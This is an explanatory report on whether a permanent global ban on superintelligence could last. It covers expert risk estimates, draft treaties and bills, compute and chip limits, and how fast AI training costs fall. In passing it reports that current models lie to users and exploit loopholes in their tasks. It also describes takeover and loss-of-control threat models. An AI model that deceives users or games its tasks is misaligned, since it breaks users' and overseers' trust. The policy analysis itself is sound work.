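# A Permanent Global Ban on Superintelligence: Falling Computing Costs and the Incentives of World Leaders

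## What a permanent ban would have to achieve

Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, including science, engineering, strategy and AI design. No such system exists yet. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build one, and some scientists and public figures want governments to forbid it. A permanent global ban would cover every country, with no end date and no condition for lifting it. Whether such a ban could last depends mostly on how cheap AI becomes and on what the leaders of a few powerful states want.

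### Why some researchers want superintelligence forbidden

The worry comes from how developers make modern AI. They use an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights what the system is aiming at or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that no one can install a chosen goal by hand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting AI development. They also point out that current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts.

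Researchers call this mismatch of goals misalignment, and they call the unsolved problem of preventing it alignment. In a weak system, misalignment is a nuisance. A system that could out-plan all of humanity might remove people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or might pursue a goal that gives no weight to human survival. Humanity could go extinct, or people could live on with no further say over their future. Many risk estimates combine these two outcomes.

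The speed at which AI could improve makes a permanent ban harder to maintain. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so on, an idea now called recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sets out the steps toward it. Before 2023, humans wrote all the code that goes into AI. Then chatbots began to help, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) took over whole pieces of work, and today agents hand work to other agents. The remaining step is for agents to design and train their own successors.

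Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that this last step is near. Programs can already rewrite parts of their own code, but people supply the objectives. Klainerman compares this to biology, where chemists can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one. If Klainerman is right that machines do not invent new concepts, superintelligence is far off and a ban has little to forbid. But the case for danger does not strictly need a runaway loop. Human engineers might build an uncontrollable system without one, only more slowly, and Scher and colleagues treat automated research as a way it could happen sooner.

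### How far the estimates differ

No experiment can measure this risk, so every estimate is a judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did as much as anyone to create the field, estimate 10–20% and 20%, respectively.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. One question was about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers.

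A newer survey, from May and June 2026, asked about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. That is a reason to slow AI progress, but it is not enough to justify a permanent ban.

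Some of the disagreement looks very hard to resolve. An older study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%.

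O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction, arguing that this treats them as if they had privileged access to the future. In mid-2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. This is a useful corrective to the impression that the field talks only about extinction, but it doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% may still worry more about fraud. The survey is also old for such a fast-moving field. In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could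 kill all humans"* (2026).

Expert estimates of the danger from superintelligence range from near zero to very high, so a president can find a distinguished scientist to support either building it or holding back. Current expert opinion will therefore not lead every government to the same conclusion about a ban.

### What it takes to make an AI system

Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, on thousands of specialized chips in a data center. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Using the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference.

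*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of that period, performs roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at full speed. One A100 would therefore need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand, working perfectly, would need eleven weeks.

A ban is conceivable only because training requires thousands of chips that are expensive and made by few firms, and a hall full of them is hard to hide. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips. Aguirre cites leaked figures suggesting that about 128 A100s were enough to run GPT-4 at a satisfactory speed. A ban therefore has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once the weights exist, a thief or a defecting government needs only enough hardware to run them.

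Developers can also use better algorithms and data to reach the same ability with fewer operations. As Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a cap on training compute therefore does not stop progress by itself. Under a fixed cap, models would keep improving, but more slowly. To stop the improvement, a government would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research into algorithms, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

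### Ban, halt and pause

Much of what newspapers call a ban on superintelligence is not permanent. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among the early signatories. They want a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support for it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is also conditional. It would last, potentially for decades, until conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research are met.

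A pause ends on a set date, whatever has happened in the meantime. Longer delays can have a target date too. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes postponing superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can slow the technology but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so they reject the premise of a permanent ban.

Few authors defend permanence without qualification. Aguirre comes close, arguing for an indefinite limit and against building superhuman general-purpose AI "Not now, perhaps not ever." The argument depends on the claim that weaker, more controllable systems can deliver nearly everything people want from AI. If so, a permanent ban sacrifices little, but if superintelligence would cure diseases that nothing else can, the losses from the ban grow every year it holds, and so does the temptation to end it.

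Governments could write such a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which Finke reviews, a treaty without an exit clause generally gives its members no right to leave. The United Nations Charter is one such treaty. However, all the parties can still agree to end a treaty, and a single party can in some cases appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but names one likely scenario, in which a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Cheaper computing produces that situation, although a member might struggle to argue that nobody had foreseen it.

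Declaring a ban permanent is easier than keeping it in force. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban has a 1% chance of breaking down in any given year. It would then have a 95% chance of lasting five years, a 74% chance of lasting thirty years, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and about a 5% chance of lasting three centuries. For an even chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to stay below 0.7%. A century contains twenty-five American presidential elections and several changes of leadership in China, and any new government might take a different view of the danger. Assuming a constant risk is also optimistic if superintelligence gets easier to build every year.

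A conditional halt has to achieve less, because it only has to last until the problem that prompted it is solved. It is probably also easier to sign, since governments like to have a way out. But the difference shrinks if alignment turns out to be very hard, because a halt whose conditions are never met is in effect permanent and has to survive the same elections as a permanent ban. A permanent ban does have one small advantage in that no one can argue over whether the conditions for lifting it have been met.

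### Two obstacles, and how they connect

The falling cost of AI is one obstacle. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability has dropped by about a factor of three each year. They warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Inspectors who look for giant data centers today would later have to find computers that fit in a single room. A new method could also deliver several years of this progress at once, with little warning.

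A permanent ban also depends on the incentives of governments. Every state that could build superintelligence, including authoritarian ones, would have to judge that building it is riskier than not building it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. A deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would likely hold for a couple of years, until another country caught up.

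These obstacles make each other worse. A leader benefits from keeping a ban if nobody builds superintelligence. If others can break the ban cheaply and in secret, the leader who complies gives up the benefits of superintelligence but still faces much of the danger from someone else's. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may at some point weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Elon Musk has already reasoned this way as the head of a company, indicating that he joined the race because it would go on without him.

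How much governments fear superintelligence also affects how much it costs to break the ban. Frightened governments will pay for inspections, restrict chip sales and perhaps restrict research, which keeps cheating expensive. Half-hearted governments will let the cost fall until the ban is no longer worth much to them.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

For decades recursive self-improvement was an abstract idea about the distant future. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that it now seems plausible, because frontier systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently over long periods. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately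 pacing that development, a request that falls far short of a ban.

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. One common measure is the length of the software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that the best AI completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours on April 20, when the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours less than three weeks after the survey opened. The same experts were asked when affordable AI would outdo skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming this happens this century, and their median date was 2050. On their view, a ban that lapsed in 2050 would have mainly covered the years when it mattered least.

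On September 8, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Klainerman recounts that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. The same day, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Within days, his posts had more than 170 million views, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of frontier models. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

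The argument has since moved into ordinary politics. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) describes a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, but only about half, or slightly fewer, said the same of competing with China. President Trump has nonetheless resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain the advantage.

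## What the draft bans say

Several proposals for a ban have been published, ranging from a one-sentence appeal to a full treaty. They show what their writers think a ban needs. Readers can check whether the rules are consistent and whether older treaties contain similar ones, but not whether any government would sign or comply. Scher and colleagues, whose November 2025 agreement is the most detailed proposal, write of their own plan that precedent shows it "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective." They also judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

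### Limits on training and chips

The agreement by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, most of which support a ban by its members on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, present at the data center, would both have to agree in writing before the run began. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. Anyone can download many of these, so governments cannot take them back but can try to stop people from improving them.

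This ceiling is low. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as it allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. The drafters set the limit far below superintelligence because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be fatal.

The draft bans would let people keep using the models that exist when the agreement starts. In 2025 this was a fairly safe concession, because those models could do little to advance AI research by themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate a large part of that research, governments would have to control the use of finished models too, which requires more invasive checks. The leading companies now believe they may be close to that point. A government that adopted the text unchanged in December 2026 would therefore take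 a bigger risk than its drafters had in mind.

Under the second main rule, no one could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Members would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared sites, though private owners could retain ownership of their chips.

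Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed with low-precision arithmetic, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the two rules by accident, and someone cheating with one small hidden cluster would need about two years to complete a single forbidden run.

The margin disappears if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute required for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the same sixteen chips could produce it in a week. Limits on training and chips are not enough for a long ban, as Scher and colleagues recognize.

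### Limits on research and trade

That is why the agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but include them. The restricted topics are better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which members must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

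The authors think this is workable because there are few relevant experts; they estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They propose that governments interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Their argument is strongest for the current way of building AI, which takes large teams and a lot of hardware. They concede that a few people using ordinary computers and a very different approach might escape notice.

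Countries outside the agreement generally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Even between members, a sale of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, since a country could otherwise join, build factories and then leave. Those two governments could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling.

The trade rules also give countries an incentive to join. Countries that sign may keep and use AI chips under supervision, while those that refuse lose their supply and risk sabotage. This is a strong incentive for a country that imports all its chips. It is much weaker for the United States and China, whose membership matters most, because US companies design most of the world's AI chips and China is building its own supply chain.

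### Who decides and who enforces

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier proposal from the same circle of writers on the If Anyone Builds It website, proposes a council closer to the United Nations. It would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most questions by majority.

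The later draft is more realistic about power, but its enforcement is weaker as a result. Under the earlier draft, a majority could send inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice. The later draft requires consensus for such an inspection, so the United States or China could veto one on its own soil. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the rules. The later draft relies on each country's intelligence services to watch the other, and requires both countries to run their own verification.

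If a country tries to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centers. A member could do this on its own judgment if it had credible evidence. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over, and the council would review the action. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate.

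Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for this, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In each of their military and cyber examples, strong states attacked a much weaker one. We cannot infer from these cases what would happen if China had credible evidence of a secret American project, or the United States of a Chinese one. Two nuclear powers would find it very hard to keep a promise not to retaliate against each other.

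MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Its summary describes a path starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governments would then set up secure lines between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and only later adopt verifiable limits. Each step is easier to imagine than the full agreement, but the longer the early steps take, the harder the full limits become to enforce.

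### Changing the limits

The procedure for lowering the limits matters as much as the starting numbers. In the 2025 agreement, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as a protection against pressure to relax the limits. It does provide that protection, but it also lets a reluctant member block tightening. If the two governments disagree, the limit stays the same, and any algorithmic progress that the research ban fails to prevent makes it looser in effect every year. The limits would have been easier to tighten under their earlier draft, which used majority votes.

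In an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a ban above the same 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. Miotti acknowledges in the text that the thresholds will have to come down. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. An international agency would later take over the adjustments, but members would still have to negotiate its creation.

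This older treaty is far stricter in one respect, because it forbids possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, which would have meant switching off GPT-4. It is weaker in other respects. Governments would report their own hardware and refer suspected violations to the Security Council, and most of the system for verifying compliance would be set up later. The treaty would also enter into force once any two states had ratified it, so two small countries with no AI industry could bring it into force with no practical effect.

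### How long a ban lasts and how a country leaves

Scher and colleagues intend the 2025 agreement as a conditional halt, and its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". But Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and none of the fifteen articles contains a test for ending it, so someone who read only the articles could take it for a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a record of success in alignment research, agreement among experts on methods that work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are only suggestions. Only the council could lift the halt, and the other members would have no vote.

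A member could leave if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests in danger, a formula taken from arms control treaties. The rest of the exit clause is much harsher than usual. The country would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with ninety days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still be open to sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The paper also mentions kill switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's clusters, but the draft does not include them.

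Under these terms, a government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence would have to give up its chips first. It would do better to cheat in secret, or to keep the chips openly and dare the others to act. The agreement's best defense against open defiance is the threat of force. Scher and colleagues themselves note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its bomb program despite sanctions.

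The draft lists two dangers it cannot rule out: countries that never join, and secret projects run by states that did. According to the draft, leaders who fear a rival's secret project may consider scrapping the agreement. No exit clause can settle that choice, because it depends on what the leader believes. A leader convinced that any superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to start a competing project and would try to stop the rival's instead. A leader who thinks the first builder could control the result would be tempted to race. The draft works well for the first kind of leader, but it can only make leaving less attractive to the second.

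### Defining superintelligence in law

A ban also has to specify what people may not build. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the clearest example of how difficult this is. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules.

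Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

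The sponsors have not been consistent about the first definition. The press release that Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability.

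It matters a great deal whether a ban covers systems that "match" people or only those that "exceed" them. The industry calls a system that matches people across most tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI), and superintelligence is supposed to be the stage after it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model named Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the "match" version would have outlawed a product already on sale. The "exceed" version leaves more room, but a system can exceed people at most tasks and still fail at some easy ones, which raises the question of how many failures should keep it legal.

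Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but existing models sometimes deceive their users, so this clause, read literally, might cover much of the current market. The bill includes prison terms, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so the definition would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

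Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI with cognitive abilities so far above human level that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. This describes the danger very well but is useless by itself as a legal test, because the only conclusive proof would be the destruction of humanity. They therefore presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a court would only have to count the FLOP used in training.

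Drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A compute threshold can be measured in advance, though it would ban many harmless systems and might miss a dangerous one trained efficiently. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty combines a compute limit with a flat prohibition on human-level AI of any size. Applying that prohibition before training would again require predicting a model's abilities.

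None of the texts that define superintelligence can be enforced through the definition alone. In practice, a government would have to ban an earlier, more ordinary activity, such as carrying out a large training run or keeping a stock of unregistered chips. It would then have to keep persuading people that this activity deserves a harsh penalty, which gets harder as the banned training runs and chip stocks get smaller.

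### How permanent the other proposals are

The Sanders and Casar bill is the only one of these texts whose sponsors plainly call the ban permanent. "Permanent" means less in a national law than in a treaty, because a later Congress could repeal the ban. The bill would bind only the United States, though it would direct the government to seek agreements that stop superintelligence elsewhere. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

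The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, Fortune reports, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. That objection is stronger against a long pause on all advanced AI than against a ban on superintelligence alone, unless the benefits turn out to require superintelligence. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

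The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 has no threshold, inspectors or penalties. It also does not specify who would decide whether its two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public support, have been met. The requirement for public support is unusual because it would keep a superintelligence illegal if the public did not want it, even if every scientist considered it safe.

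The statement has impressively broad support. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among those who called for the prohibition. The statement's brevity probably helped, because Bannon and Rice can agree that superintelligence should wait without agreeing to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

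Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition that deters everyone else with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The 2023 treaty would have let the international agency lift its limit on "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely. The 2026 essay has no such condition, because Miotti sees no technical solution in sight. ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

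Miotti relies on rare chips and huge data centers to make a ban enforceable, but argues for urgency by warning that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could shrink until monitoring is impossible. If so, the coalition would have to stop this shrinking as well as sign early. Scher and colleagues consider restrictions on research and chip design necessary for this, but Miotti does not propose them.

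| Text | Scope | Duration | Threshold | Adjustment | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | Development, possession and use; all member states | Until an agency has compelling evidence of safety | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation above 10²¹ | Yearly conference, later an agency | Six months' notice |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public support | None | None | None |
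| Scher and colleagues, 2025 agreement | Training, chips and research; members, with force possible against others | Unlimited on paper; meant to last until development is safe | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitoring above 10²² | US–China consensus; emergency changes for 30 days | Twelve months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 bill | Development and deployment; United States only | Permanent ban, temporary pause | Capabilities; no FLOP figure in the summary | New federal department writes the rules for advanced AI | Repeal by Congress |
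| Miotti, 2026 essay | Development of superintelligence; a coalition that deters outsiders | No end date or lifting condition | None | None | None |

### The argument about the missing exit plan

Some critics of the MIRI agreement share the fears behind it but think it has a serious gap because it does not explain how the halt would end. They would prefer governments to take control of AI development and let it continue slowly, with each step depending on evidence that people can control the next system. They argue that three decades is a long time to hold an agreement together, and that governments may pull out before anyone has used the time well. They also expect the research ban to slow the alignment work that could end the halt, because alignment researchers learn by experimenting on capable models and increasingly use them as assistants.

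Defenders reply that the agreement does include a way to end the ban, because a council has the power to change the rules. Once somebody produces a credible safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe, the council can examine it. Defenders argue that council members will know far more by then than anyone writing a treaty today, so a detailed test written now would be false precision.

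This reply is only half convincing, because it explains who would decide but not why they would agree. If American researchers were the first to produce a good safety case, China would have to approve a step that might give its main rival a decisive lead. Under the consensus rule, it could block that step by doing nothing. A test agreed in advance would make such a refusal harder to defend, though a badly written test could let a dangerous system through. Without an agreed test, the halt continues by default, and an agreement meant to be temporary could become permanent because two governments do not trust each other.

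Scher and colleagues have a better answer on the research ban. They doubt that the first AI systems able to do alignment research would be safe to rely on, and they think systems strong enough to solve the hard problems might already be too dangerous to create. Their proposal would still let the technical body authorize runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations, as long as neither the United States nor China objected. Both camps therefore allow some work on stronger models, but they disagree about whether it should be the rule or a rare exception. Which is better depends on how much alignment researchers can learn from weaker models, and nobody has yet tested that under a halt.

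## How fast the cost of AI is falling

How quickly the drafts' limits on training and chips lose effectiveness depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. There are three separate measures of this: how much computation a fixed sum of money buys (hardware price-performance), how much computation a developer needs to train a model to a fixed level of ability, and how much customers pay to use a model of that level. The price of use has fallen fastest, but it is a poor guide to how soon someone could train a forbidden system in secret.

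All of these falling costs are for a fixed level of ability. The most capable models cost more to train every year because developers keep building larger ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest runs have now likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger training runs make the leading developers easier to spot, but more groups can follow them as it becomes cheaper to match older models.

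### Chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, has the newest estimate for hardware. It found that the computing performance of AI chips per dollar rose about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI's researchers divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by what the buyers paid, in constant dollars.

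An older Epoch AI study found that the performance per dollar of graphics chips grew more slowly. It doubled every 2.46 years for all the chips in the data and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or about 1.3-fold and 1.4-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses a figure of 1.3.

The new rate may be faster partly because of timing. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One such jump in three years of data is weak evidence for a long-run rate. However, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, or roughly 1.5-fold growth a year. Epoch AI uses manufacturers' performance specifications, and a real training run may get much less out of a new chip.

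Better chips don't loosen the limit in the MIRI draft. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a new chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. But better chips do make the limit cheaper to break. A smuggler with a fixed budget can buy about 50% more computing power each year, and newer chips take up less room than older chips with the same total computing power.

### Training a model of fixed ability

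Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a limit on operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all of which had taken standard tests of how well they predict the next word in a text. The error on such a test, called the loss, falls in a regular way as models get bigger and train on more text:

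L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Ho and colleagues let each weight and each word of text count for more as the years passed, and estimated the yearly rate that best fitted the results. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, which means it falls nearly threefold a year.

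The halving time is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues first reported a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. In the version they published at the NeurIPS conference, the 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a 1.5-fold to 64-fold fall per year.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total saving of about 22,000-fold, but the data contain no direct example of a saving that large. A covert project would rely on extremely small models matching much larger ones, and Ho and colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that this is possible.

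Predicting the next word is also not the ability that worries people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. It models ability as k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

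To estimate k, they needed families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. They had enough data on only three, all from Meta's Llama series. With an average k of 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. But k is part of an exponent, so small errors in it have large effects. The three Llama families give yearly falls of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Because the range is so wide, the result does not refute the older threefold estimate, though it does suggest that tests of next-word prediction had not exaggerated the trend.

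According to the benchmark study, the ability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. So if researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate, models would still improve at about half the recent pace under a fixed cap on training compute.

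In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations to measure how much compute each one saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 at small scale. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far short of 22,000.

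They think most of the missing progress comes from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The main one is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. When they extrapolate from their experiments to the typical training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they can account for a 3,360-fold saving since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. This is a long extrapolation, because their own models had at most 29 million weights.

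For now, this finding does little to help a ban, although it suggests that a small hidden run would gain less from new methods than a large one. The very low savings apply to runs of around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, and sixteen H100s working for a year could perform tens of millions of times as many operations. They could even exceed the run size at which Gundlach and colleagues get their 3,360-fold figure. A hidden cluster of modern chips is small only compared with the frontier. The finding would be more reassuring if future innovations saved computation only in runs of, say, 10²⁶ FLOP and above.

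Both the 2024 estimate and the experiments leave out what developers do after the main phase of training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that this later work adds another threefold gain each year. If that is right, the combined rate is closer to ninefold. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models alone was equivalent to using ten times as much compute in the main phase, although such models cost more to run.

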